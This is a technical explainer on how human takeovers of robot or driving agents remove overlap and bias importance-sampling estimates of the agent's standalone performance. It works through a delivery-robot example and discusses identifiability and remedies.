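# Lost overlap when a human always takes over from an AI agent in risky states

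## Human takeovers, logs and importance sampling

A human takeover happens when a person supervising an automated agent, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, stops the agent and acts in its place. Takeovers keep an unreliable agent from doing damage. The system logs each situation, the action taken and the result, and people may later want to use that log to judge the agent. If the human took over every time things became dangerous, the log contains only human behaviour in the dangerous situations. Importance sampling, the standard way to judge an agent from logged data, depends on overlap between the logged behaviour and the agent's, which can be missing in those situations.

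This arrangement is easiest to see in robot learning. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a driving agent to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The agent drove until a human expert judged that it had entered an unsafe region. The expert then took over by turning the steering wheel, brought the car back to safety and pressed a button to return control. Researchers call this scheme "human-gated". *BlenDAgger* (2026) also describes the "robot-gated" alternative, in which the robot asks for an expert when it is unsure or in a risky state. Human gating is still in use, for example in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which starts from a set-up where the expert takes control when the agent makes mistakes.

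Takeovers can make up much of the data. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on a real robot arm. Under HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the arm while it learns, the human intervention rate averaged 54% over five tasks, ranging from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel.

The goal of these projects is to train a better agent, and the human's recoveries are very useful for that. Kelly and colleagues add only the human's actions to their training data. Estimating how the agent would do on its own requires different information from the log.

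### The executed policy

The definitions here are mostly the usual ones from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their actions. A state (s) describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position, its speed and the surface under its wheels. An action (a) is something the robot can do in that state. An episode is one complete run, such as one delivery, recorded as a finite sequence of states and actions with their rewards. The only reward here is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average reward it would earn, which here is its success rate.

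Three rules are at work in a system with takeovers:

- The agent policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s.
- The human policy, h(a|s), is the probability that the human chooses a in s when the human is in control.
- The takeover rule, g(s), is the probability that the human takes control in s.

There are two ways for an action to end up in the log. Either the human has control, with probability g(s), and chooses it, or the agent has control, with probability 1 − g(s), and chooses it. Adding the two gives the executed policy:

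b(a|s) = g(s)·h(a|s) + (1 − g(s))·π(a|s)

Kelly and colleagues write their system in the same form, with g equal to 0 inside a "permitted set" of states that the human considers safe and 1 everywhere else. This takeover rule is fixed, with no chance involved. The takeover states, R, are those where g = 1. DAgger, the older method that Kelly and colleagues modified, instead uses a weighted coin toss at each step, which puts g strictly between 0 and 1.

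Where g = 0, b equals π, so the log is a fair sample of the agent's choices. Where g = 1, b equals h and does not depend on π. A log from the supervised system (agent and human together, under the takeover rule in force) can therefore be excellent evidence about the agent in one state and contain none of its behaviour in another.

The formula makes two simplifications. It treats the takeover as depending only on the state, not on the action the agent is about to take. It also ignores what happened earlier, whereas Kelly and colleagues' driver kept control until choosing to give it back. The easiest way to fix the second simplification is to include who had control a moment ago in the state.

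### Judging one policy from another's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy (the target policy) using data from a different policy (the behaviour policy). Here the target policy is π, the agent on its own, and the behaviour policy is b.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to run the target policy to estimate how good it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an example from a health trial called HeartSteps. Five times a day for 42 days, a phone app decided at random whether to send inactive adults a suggestion to move, sending one with probability 0.6 whenever they were available. From this one log, researchers estimated the long-run results of three other policies: never sending a suggestion, always sending one, and sending one only at home or at work. The estimates were too imprecise to rank the three, but the log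 did contain both choices, sending and not sending, for the analysis to use.

Reweighting is one way to get from b to π. Suppose a robot comes to a crossing where it can either brake or drive on. Left to itself, the agent brakes with probability 0.3 and drives on with probability 0.7. The human brakes with probability 0.9. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the human takes control on a random half of the visits. The executed policy then brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and drives on with probability 0.4. Braking leads to success 90% of the time and driving on 60% of the time. A log of 1,000 visits would, on average, look like this:

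| Action | Agent policy π | Executed policy b | Visits | Successes | Weight π/b | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 600 | 540 | 0.5 | 270 |
| Drive on | 0.7 | 0.4 | 400 | 240 | 1.75 | 420 |

The raw success rate is 780 in 1,000, or 0.78. This is correct for the supervised system but too high for the agent, because the log contains twice as much braking as the agent would do. The importance weight, π/b, corrects the proportions by counting each braking visit as 0.5 and each driving-on visit as 1.75. The weighted total is 690 in 1,000, which matches the agent's true success rate at the crossing, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69.

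This works in general because b cancels. Write r(a) for the average outcome of action a. The expected value of a weighted outcome is

Σ b(a) · [π(a)/b(a)] · r(a) = Σ π(a) · r(a)

and the right-hand side is the value of the agent policy. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought this old statistical identity to reinforcement learning. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated logs equals the true value whatever the size of each log. It is also consistent: as a single log grows, the estimate converges on the true value.

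An episode usually contains many decisions, and its weight is the product of the ratios π/b at each of them. The ratio is 1 in every state where the human never takes over, so an episode that visits only such states has a weight of 1.

Treating the result as a fact about the agent requires two further assumptions, both of which Rawat lists among the standard conditions. First, an action must have the same consequences whoever performs it. If the human brakes gently and the agent slams the brakes on, "brake" is two different actions, and data on one can't be used for the other. Second, the recorded state must include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This may not hold with human supervisors because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, they have many sources of information that the agent lacks. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian the sensors missed, braking will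 look worse than it is, because the log will contain the braking but not the pedestrian.

### The overlap condition

The cancellation needs one more thing. Dividing by b(a) makes no sense when b(a) is zero, so every action that the agent might take must have some chance of appearing in the log. This is the overlap condition, also known as positivity or coverage. For every state s that the agent would reach on its own with positive probability, and every action a,

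if π(a|s) > 0, then b(a|s) > 0.

The condition applies in one direction only. If the human sometimes takes actions that the agent never would, those actions get a weight of zero and drop out harmlessly. Precup and colleagues require b to give every action a positive probability in every state, but the weaker condition is enough for evaluating one particular agent. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning (2016)* proves that if the weaker condition holds, any sequence of events in an episode that is impossible under the behaviour policy is also impossible under the target policy.

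Teaching slides from McGill University (2022) include the corollary that b must involve some chance in every state where it differs from π. If b always picks the same action in some state, overlap allows the agent only that action, so the two policies must agree there. If a human in control always reacts to a given danger in the same way, overlap therefore holds in that state only if the agent would have reacted identically, in which case there was little reason to take over.

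Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish structural violations of the overlap condition, where the probability of an action is exactly zero for part of the population, from practical violations, where it is positive but tiny.

Stroke treatment is a clear example of structural lost overlap. According to *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. If doctors always follow this rule, their records will contain no late-arriving patients who received the drugs, no matter how many years the records cover.

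More data can fix a practical violation, though it may take a great deal. If the executed policy at the crossing drives on only once in 1,000 visits on average, while the agent would still do so 70% of the time, the weight on driving on is 0.7/0.001 = 700. In a log of 1,000 visits, there is a 37% chance that nobody drives on, and the estimate is then about 0.27. If one visit contains a successful drive, the estimate jumps to about 0.97. The true value is still 0.69, and the estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error (the typical size of its miss) is about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten million visits would reduce the standard error to about 0.005.

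Long episodes can also make the estimate unusable, even when the policies overlap and no single probability is small, because the weights multiply. Rawat calculated the variance of the product of the weights for a simple model of family home visits, in which the behaviour policy never gave either action a probability below 0.2. The variance was 2.8 for episodes of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. When he estimated these variances from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, because nearly all of the variance came from episodes too rare to appear in the simulation.

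One way to reduce the variance, described by Precup and colleagues, is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. This makes the estimate biased but often much more stable. Adjustments of this kind can't supply data on an action with probability zero.

Practical and structural violations differ in whether the agent's value is identified. A quantity is identified if, given the stated assumptions, only one value of it fits an infinitely long log, in which every probability is known exactly. Rawat frames this as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Under a practical violation, the agent's value is identified but hard to estimate. Under a structural violation, two agents of different quality can produce the same infinite log, so telling them apart requires a further assumption. *Causal inference and effect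 estimation using observational data* warns that such assumptions typically can't be fully tested statistically.

Giving every action some probability in every state would restore overlap. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap (2023)* mentions a behaviour policy that does this by picking all actions equally often, but notes that it can be ethically or financially prohibitive in high-stakes settings. That objection is especially strong here, because the human takes over in the states where a bad action does the most harm.

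### The delivery robot example

Suppose a delivery robot completes 10,000 episodes under human supervision. In 9,000 of them, the robot never comes near an icy slope, the human never intervenes, and the robot delivers its parcel 95% of the time. In the other 1,000, the robot reaches the slope, and the human takes over every time and succeeds 90% of the time.

We can treat the slope as a single decision. The human always drives down slowly along the kerb. The agent would always drive straight down at normal speed and succeed 30% of the time. The log contains no data on that success rate because the human always takes over before the agent can try.

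The logged success rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945

and the agent's true value is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

The slope has a one-tenth share in both sums. The human does nothing before the slope, so the agent alone would reach it just as often.

Without the human, the system loses 1,150 deliveries in 10,000 instead of 550, so a drop of six percentage points in the success rate more than doubles the number of failures. The figure of 0.945 accurately describes the supervised system, but it would mislead a company that was considering removing the supervisor.

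The slope is the only takeover state. There, g = 1 and b = h, so b gives driving straight down probability zero while π gives it probability one, which is a structural violation of overlap. A second robot that behaved identically everywhere else but could get down the slope 80% of the time would have a true value of 0.935, and its log under the same supervisor would have the same distribution.

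## How a fixed takeover rule breaks importance sampling

In a takeover state, the behavior policy b equals the human's policy h, so the importance weight π/b becomes π(a|s)/h(a|s). The numerator may be unknown because nobody recorded what the agent would have done, and the denominator may be zero because the human never does what the agent would have done. These problems are easy to confuse because both look like missing data about the agent, but better record-keeping can fix only the first.

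### The unknown numerator

Whether the numerator is missing depends on the logging software. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which an operator can take over a robot arm. The arm then carries out the operator's action instead of the agent's, and the system stores the intervention as training data. The description of this step doesn't mention storing the action the agent would have taken.

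Hugging Face's LeRobot robotics software keeps even less by default. When collecting human corrections, it records only the periods when the human is correcting the robot, according to the documentation page *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*. A delivery company using this default would have 1,000 recordings of a human on the slope and nothing from the other 9,000 deliveries. An optional setting records the autonomous periods too.

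Keeping the numerator is not hard. The system in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) queries the agent for an action every 0.2 seconds, whoever is in control, and stores that action next to the human's. This record is a shadow log. An analyst could also reconstruct the numerator afterwards by running a saved copy of the agent on the recorded states, but this requires the exact version that was in use and everything it would have observed. If the agent learns during the session, as in HIL-SERL, the analyst would need many saved versions.

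Knowing the numerator isn't enough to work out what the agent's action would have led to. With a shadow log, the company would know that its robot would have driven straight down the icy slope, but not whether the parcel would have arrived.

### The zero denominator

Overlap can hold even when the human takes over every time. Suppose an obstacle appears, and the agent on its own would brake with probability 0.4 and swerve with probability 0.6. The human always takes over, then brakes with probability 0.9 or swerves with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for braking and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for swerving. Both are finite, so reweighting works as it did at the crossing, even though the agent never had control at the obstacle. The human's swerves can be used to estimate the results of the agent's, as long as a swerve has the same consequences whoever performs it.

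Now suppose that the human always brakes. The weight on braking is 0.4/1 = 0.4. The agent would swerve with probability 0.6, but the log contains no swerves, and collecting more data under the same rule won't add any.

The second human is more realistic, because supervisors usually take over to prevent what the agent is about to do. In *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots with human help, the operator steps in when the robot seems about to fail, break something or end up too far off course to recover. Someone who takes the wheel to prevent a swerve is unlikely to swerve. Overlap is more likely when the takeover doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do, for example if a company requires a human to drive whenever the car passes a school. There, the human and the agent may well choose among the same few actions.

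Differences between supervisors can also create overlap. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes an existing approach that treats several logging policies as one combined policy. If one supervisor always takes over on the slope and another never does, their pooled log has overlap there. However, who was on duty must not depend on anything that affects the outcome, such as the weather. If every supervisor follows the same fixed rule, pooling their logs adds no overlap.

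The same problem arises outside robotics wherever a system logs data under a hard rule. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) discusses online ad auctions in which the highest bidder always wins, so the losing ads have no chance of being shown. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives a toy example with three items, which can appear in six orders. A system that always shows the same order provides no support for the other five. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists safety constraints among the common causes of this problem.

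### The size of the bias

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out what a zero denominator does to the estimate. They study contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision: the system sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward. Write U(s) for the set of actions that have zero probability under b in state s, and r(s,a) for the average reward of action a in that state. Only supported actions can appear in the log, so the expected value of the importance sampling estimate is

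E_s[ Σ_{a∉U(s)} b(a|s) · (π(a|s)/b(a|s)) · r(s,a) ] = E_s[ Σ_{a∉U(s)} π(a|s) · r(s,a) ]

where E_s is the average over states. The agent's true value is the same sum taken over all actions. Subtracting it leaves

bias = −E_s[ Σ_{a∈U(s)} π(a|s) · r(s,a) ]

The estimate is therefore too low by the reward the agent would have earned from unsupported actions. If braking at the obstacle succeeds 90% of the time and swerving 50%, the agent's true success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. With a human who always brakes, the estimate converges to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

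The support divergence, D, measures how much of the agent's behaviour is missing:

D = E_s[ Σ_{a∈U(s)} π(a|s) ]

This is the probability that the agent, left alone, would take an action the log can't contain. It is 0.6 at the obstacle and 0.1 for the delivery robot, which reaches the slope in one delivery out of ten and always drives straight down.

Sachdeva and colleagues also prove that the expected average weight and D add up to 1, so analysts can estimate D by subtracting the average weight in the log from 1. The delivery robot's log has 9,000 episodes with a weight of 1 and 1,000 with a weight of 0, so the average is 0.9 and the estimate of D is 0.1.

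However, the average weight can be low even when overlap holds. If the executed policy very rarely drives on at the crossing, a log may by chance contain no visit where it did. The average weight is then about 0.3, and D appears to be 0.7 when it is actually zero. The guarantee that Sachdeva and colleagues give for this method weakens as the smallest positive probability in the log gets smaller.

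The bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. Suppose that a developer picks whichever policy has the highest estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for some reward distributions, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) × (the largest D among the candidate policies)

even with infinite data. Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. To see why for success rates, imagine that every supported action fails and every unsupported action succeeds. Every candidate gets an estimate of zero, so the estimates give no reason to pick one that would succeed.

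Their example uses rewards from −1 to 0, with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6, its unsupported actions could all earn −1 and account for −0.6 of its value. The importance sampling estimate of its value leaves those actions out and comes to −0.1, the same as the good policy's value. This is a worst case, and the unsupported actions may earn higher rewards in practice, but there is no way to check this from the log.

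### Three remedies

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three ways of learning a policy from such a log:

- Restrict the actions. Set the probability of every unsupported action to zero and scale up the rest.
- Fill in the missing rewards. The filled-in value can be the lowest possible reward or a prediction from a regression model fitted to the log. The doubly robust estimator, which combines a regression model with importance weights, also fills the gaps with the model's predictions.
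- Restrict the policies. Consider only policies whose support divergence is below a chosen limit.

The experiments turned two datasets into logged decisions. For CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten classes, the action was to choose a label and the reward was 1 for the correct one. For credit-card records, 20 features of each record served as the situation and the other eight as the rewards for eight possible actions. The experiments then made the logging policy increasingly deterministic and set any probability below 0.01 to zero, until about 80% of actions had no support.

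Plain importance sampling got worse as support shrank. Restricting the actions also did badly, probably because it often removed the best action. It also benefited least from extra data. Filling in predicted rewards tended to work better than filling in the lowest reward.

The doubly robust estimator and the restriction on policies did well on both datasets. The doubly robust estimator became much less effective when Sachdeva and colleagues weakened its regression model by giving it fewer input features. This did not affect the restriction on policies, which uses no regression model. The restriction's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. (A caption in the paper calls these figures error rates, but they fit the accuracies in its charts.) Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting policies in practice.

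Their recommendation makes sense for someone who is free to choose a different policy, but someone evaluating one particular agent has fewer options. Restricting the actions means evaluating a different agent. It is also impossible for the delivery robot, because its only action on the slope is unsupported, which leaves no supported action whose probability could be scaled up. Restricting the policies either rejects the robot or accepts it with the bias still there. Filling in the missing reward does evaluate the original agent, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the value filled in.

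### Why clipping the weights does not help

Clipping is a standard way to stabilize importance sampling. The analyst chooses a cap and either reduces every larger weight to the cap or sets it to zero. This lowers the variance because a few episodes with very large weights can no longer dominate the result.

Each weight in the delivery robot's log is either 1 or 0, so clipping the weights at any cap above 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The problem is that the log contains none of the robot's own attempts at the slope, and clipping can only change the weights of logged episodes.

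Clipping can produce a similar gap even where overlap holds. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, show that a clipped estimate leaves out part of the new policy's reward, and that the missing part comes from actions the new policy chooses much more often than the old one. These are the actions a company most wants to know about. On data from a commercial recommender system, they found no cap that controlled both variance and bias, because an acceptable variance required a cap below 10² and a guarantee of acceptable bias required one above 10²³.

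A larger log doesn't solve the problem either. Felicioni, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information*, derive a limit on the error of importance sampling for rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

D + √( E[w²] / (nδ) )

where w is the importance weight and n is the number of logged decisions. The second term shrinks as n grows, but D does not. Treat each delivery as one decision, so that E[w²] is 0.9, and set δ to 0.05. The limit is then about 0.142 for 10,000 deliveries and 0.104 for a million, and it never falls below 0.1.

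### Three estimates for the delivery robot

The human and the robot never choose the same action on the slope, so all 1,000 slope episodes get a weight of zero. The other 9,000 keep a weight of 1 and contain 8,550 successes. Three common ways of summarising this log give three different answers:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Implied success rate on the slope | Error if the true rate there is 30% | Error if the true rate there is 80% |
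|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 8,550 / 10,000 | 0.855 | 0% | −0.030 | −0.080 |
| Normalised weighting | 8,550 / 9,000 | 0.950 | 95% | +0.065 | +0.015 |
| Raw success rate | 9,450 / 10,000 | 0.945 | 90% | +0.060 | +0.010 |

The robot's true value is 0.885, and all three methods miss it. Each amounts to a guess about the slope.

Plain weighting divides by all 10,000 episodes but counts no successes on the slope, which is the same as assuming that the robot would fail there every time. This assumption depends on how the company scores deliveries. Suppose it gives 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0. The 9,000 ordinary episodes contain 450 failures, so plain weighting gives −450/10,000 = −0.045, equivalent to a success rate of 0.955. Plain weighting now assumes that the robot always succeeds on the slope, because it counts missing outcomes as zero and zero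 now means success. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in their credit-card data, where shifting the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale made plain importance sampling perform much worse.

Normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights, 9,000, which removes the slope from the calculation. The result correctly estimates how the robot does elsewhere. Using it as the robot's overall success rate assumes that the slope is no harder than the rest of the route. Gilotte and colleagues describe the same substitution in the normalised version of clipping, which uses performance on the part that was kept to estimate performance on the part that was cut.

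This assumption is particularly doubtful for takeovers. Rafieian's *A Matrix Completion Solution to the Problem of Ignoring the Ignorability Assumption* examines digital platforms that use fixed rules to decide which users receive a promotion or notification. Even when the analyst knows every assignment probability, standard methods recover only the average effect among users whose assignment involved some chance. The remaining users probably differ from these, because platforms select people by how strongly they expect them to respond. Human supervisors similarly take over in the states where they expect the agent to do badly.

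The raw success rate uses the human's results on the slope, so it assumes the robot would do as well there. A doubly robust estimate can give the same result. If its regression model ignores the action and predicts the average logged outcome on the slope, which is 0.90, the estimate is 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945.

The usual error bars are far too narrow. The standard error of the normalised estimate is about 0.002, but its actual error is 0.065. None of the three methods in the table is reliably the best. Plain weighting is the most accurate for the robot that succeeds on the slope 30% of the time, but the least accurate for the one that succeeds 80% of the time.

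### Long episodes

The delivery robot faces only one dangerous decision per episode. In longer tasks, an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so a single zero ratio makes the whole weight zero. If a human takes over at step 151 of 200 and does something the agent never would, the episode's weight is zero, and the 150 steps the agent completed on its own add nothing to the estimate.

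Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of leading to such a takeover, independently of the others. The probability that an episode of T steps contains none is 0.99^T:

| Steps per episode | Share of episodes with no takeover | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 6,050 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1,340 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.4 |

For episodes of 200 steps, about 87% of logged episodes get a weight of zero. With plain weighting, the expected estimate of the agent's success rate can't exceed 0.134, even if the agent would succeed every time. Normalised weighting uses only the 13% of episodes in which no takeover state came up, so its estimate is based entirely on easy runs.

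A takeover would do less damage if the human sometimes chose actions that the agent might have chosen. But takeovers often last many steps, and the episode keeps a positive weight only if the human chooses such an action at every step. If the human does so with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, the episode keeps a positive weight after a 20-step takeover only 12% of the time.

Precup and colleagues' per-decision version of importance sampling can still use some of the data. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the time of that reward, so rewards earned before a takeover still count. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as it does for a delivery.

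Even rare usable episodes are much better than none. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) includes a case with two possible worlds, one where the target policy is worth 0 and one where it is worth 1. Each logged episode has probability p of revealing which world is real, and otherwise provides no information. After n episodes, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.0001, this is about 18% after 10,000 episodes and close to zero after 100,000. If p is zero, it stays at one half however many episodes are logged, as it would for a company trying to tell the 30% robot from the 80% robot by their logs.

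## What the log identifies about the agent and what it leaves open

Even an infinitely long log would determine only some facts about the delivery robot. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) gives the usual way to prove that a quantity can't be determined from the data, which is to describe two worlds that produce the same data but differ in that quantity.

### Two pairs of worlds

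Under the supervised system, the probability of an episode is a product:

p(s₁) · b(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · b(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

Here p(s₁) is the probability of starting in state s₁, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The final state includes success or failure. Because b equals h in the takeover states R, the agent's policy there doesn't appear in the product. The consequences of actions the human never takes in R don't affect the product either, because b gives those actions probability zero. Either could therefore be different without changing the distribution of the log.

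Two robots behave identically except on the icy slope, where one would drive straight down and the other would creep along the kerb as the human does. Driving straight down succeeds 30% of the time and creeping along the kerb 90%, whoever is driving. The first robot's true value is 0.885 and the second's is 0.945. Their logs have the same distribution because neither robot ever has control on the slope. Removing the supervisor would add 600 failed deliveries per 10,000 with the first robot and none with the second.

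The value of the robot that drives straight down also depends on the town. Driving straight down succeeds 30% of the time in one town and 80% in another, perhaps because the second has a snowbank at the bottom that catches anything that slides. The slow route along the kerb succeeds 90% of the time in both. The robot is worth 0.885 in the first town and 0.935 in the second, but the human never drives straight down, so the logs again have the same distribution. To prove their worst-case result about choosing the wrong policy, Sachdeva and colleagues likewise set the rewards of actions that the log can't contain.

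If the company knew the robot's policy on the slope, it could tell the reckless robot from the careful one, but it still couldn't tell which town the robot was in.

At the obstacle, the human brakes 90% of the time and swerves 10%, so the log contains the results of both actions. Braking succeeds 90% of the time and swerving 50%. Knowing the agent's policy would therefore be enough to estimate how often it would succeed there.

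Both proofs assume the takeover depends only on the state. If the human takes over because the robot is visibly about to accelerate, the takeover is evidence about the robot's policy.

### Three questions about the takeover states

The company's ignorance about R comes down to three questions, and each needs different information:

- What would the agent do there? This needs the agent's policy in R, from a shadow log or from a copy of the agent that the company can query.
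- What would follow from those actions? This needs the results of the same actions in the same states, whoever performed them, or a substitute such as a simulator or an assumption.
- How often would the agent go on to reach the states that lie beyond R? This needs the agent's choices and their consequences at every step inside R. The average reward of each action isn't enough, because the company must know where each action leads.

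Being able to query the policy only reveals what the agent would do.

Querying is much more informative when the agent's job is to classify things. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) studies AI models that hand a case to a human whenever a score passes a fixed threshold. In one example, a platform moderates hate speech automatically and sends a small share of posts to human moderators. The developers can run the model on those posts too and compare its answers and the moderators' with the correct labels. They then know the exact effect of deferring each post: 1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise. This works because the model's answer doesn't change whether a post is hate speech. On the slope, whether the parcel arrives depends on how the robot drives, so there is no fixed label to check the robot's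 answer against.

When the developers can't query the model, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below the threshold with cases just above it. Suppose the human takes over on every slope steeper than 10 degrees. Comparing the robot at 9.9 degrees with the human at 10.1 would show how much the human helps at 10 degrees, provided that neither one's average success would change abruptly at that angle. It wouldn't show how well the robot would do at 20 degrees.

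In an example from Rawat's survey, a maintenance crew replaces machines so readily that worn machines make up only 4.7% of its log, with earlier periods given more weight. The target policy never replaces a good machine, so it would spend nearly a third of its time with worn ones. Replacing good machines makes up 85.8% of the log. Replacing worn ones, the action that matters most for judging the target policy, makes up only 4.2%. Even so, the log contains every combination of state and action needed to evaluate the target policy, so the policy's value is identified. If the crew replaced every machine before it could wear out, the log would contain no worn machines at all. Human takeovers can likewise keep the states that would have followed an agent's mistake out of the log.

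### Up to the first takeover

Suppose the agent doesn't change during logging. Until the first takeover, every action comes from π and every state follows from the agent's own actions, so any sequence of events up to that point has the same probability as it would with no supervisor. The log therefore identifies how the agent behaves before the first takeover, what rewards it earns, and when and in which state that takeover happens.

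The agent's value splits accordingly:

V(π) = E[rewards before the first takeover] + Σ_{s∈R} P(first takeover in s) · V_π(s)

where V_π(s) is the average reward the agent would earn from state s onward if it kept control. An episode with no takeover contributes all its rewards to the first term. The log identifies everything on the right-hand side except V_π(s). For the delivery robot, the equation is

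V(π) = 0.855 + 0.1 · V_π(slope)

and limits on the robot's value follow from limits on V_π(slope).

The split recovers a lot of data that importance sampling discards. In the earlier example of 200-step episodes with a 1% chance of a takeover at each step, about 1,340 of 10,000 episodes keep a positive weight, and they contain 268,000 steps. Across all 10,000 episodes, the agent takes about 857,000 steps on average before any takeover, and all of them are direct evidence of how it behaves.

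A company could use these data to compare two robots under the same takeover rule. If one robot reaches R in 5% of episodes and the other in 10%, the difference comes from the robots. But it may be a poor guide to which robot would do better alone, because the robot that reaches R more often might cope well there. The comparison is also unreliable if the supervisors differ, since a nervous supervisor takes over sooner.

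*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) includes an estimator with a similar stopping point. It follows the target policy until the first combination of state and action with no coverage in the data. An experiment varied the share of situations with coverage from 0% to 100% and compared this estimator with two standard versions, which relied on normalisation or clipping. Stopping improved accuracy specifically when coverage failed.

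The first unsupported action can come after the first takeover. At the obstacle, the human sometimes swerves as the agent would, so an analyst who knows the agent's policy can follow the agent through that takeover by reweighting. On the slope, the first unsupported action comes at the takeover itself, because the human never drives straight down.

*MOReL* (2020), a method for training agents on logged data, evaluates policies in a deliberately pessimistic model of the world. According to a theorem it relies on, the gap between a policy's value in that model and its true value depends partly on how soon the policy first reaches a state and action that the data don't adequately cover. The first takeover is the same kind of event, which is one reason its timing matters as well as whether it happens. If a robot earns most of its reward before reaching R, less of its value is unknown.

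### After the human hands control back

In many takeovers, the human hands control back to the agent before the episode ends. Suppose the route continues past the slope and the human hands control back at the bottom, in front of a narrow gate. The human leaves the robot facing the gate in 80% of cases and at an angle in the other 20%. The robot gets through 98% of the time when it starts facing the gate and 70% when it starts at an angle.

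Both of those success rates are identified, because the robot is in control at the gate and its attempts appear in the log. The overall rate in the log is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.924. But the 80% and the 20% describe where the human leaves the robot. The log doesn't show how often the robot would arrive at an angle if it came down the slope alone and survived. If it did so 90% of the time, its success rate at the gate would be 0.728. If it did so 10% of the time, the rate would be 0.952.

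The robot might also arrive in a condition that the human never leaves it in, such as sliding sideways with one wheel off the ground. The takeover rule might well leave the robot in control there, but the log contains no examples of that condition. How the robot would behave in it and how often it would occur are therefore unknown.

Some projects avoid collecting this mixed data. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains two-armed robots on jobs such as hanging up a shirt and sealing a container. When failure looks imminent, a human takes over, brings the robot back to a familiar position and completes that part of the job. The episode then ends at once, to avoid data on later parts of the job whose starting states come from a mixture of robot and human behaviour. This makes the robot harder to judge, because it also removes the robot's attempts at those later parts, which would have shown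 how well it does from each starting position.

All this assumes that the agent's choices depend only on its current state. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* distinguishes memoryless policies, which use only the current observation and the step number, from policies that can use everything observed so far. If the robot steers using the last ten seconds of video, then just after a takeover ends, that video shows the human's slow descent. The robot might treat the gate differently if it had reached the same position by speeding down the slope itself.

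If a robot acts on a memory of the last ten seconds of video, the state has to include that memory. The robot's behaviour just after it regains control is then identified only for memories that contain the human's actions, which it might never form when driving alone. This problem ends after ten seconds of uninterrupted robot control, because the video then shows only the robot's own driving. If the robot remembers the whole episode, the problem lasts until the episode ends. Data from before the first takeover are reliable in both cases, because the robot's memory at that point contains only its own actions.

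### Looser and stricter takeover rules

If the company plans to keep the supervisor and the takeover rule as they are, rather than run the robot alone, the supervised system's value is the raw success rate in the log, 0.945. No reweighting is necessary because the executed policy and the target policy are the same.

The log also identifies the value of any policy that differs from the supervised system only where there is overlap. At the obstacle, the supervised system succeeds 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86% of the time. If the human always braked, the success rate would be 90%. The company can calculate this without trying the policy because the log contains many examples of braking.

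*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) divides the value of any new policy into two parts. The observed results give the value for cases where the policy agrees with the fixed rule that produced the data, but not for cases where the two disagree.

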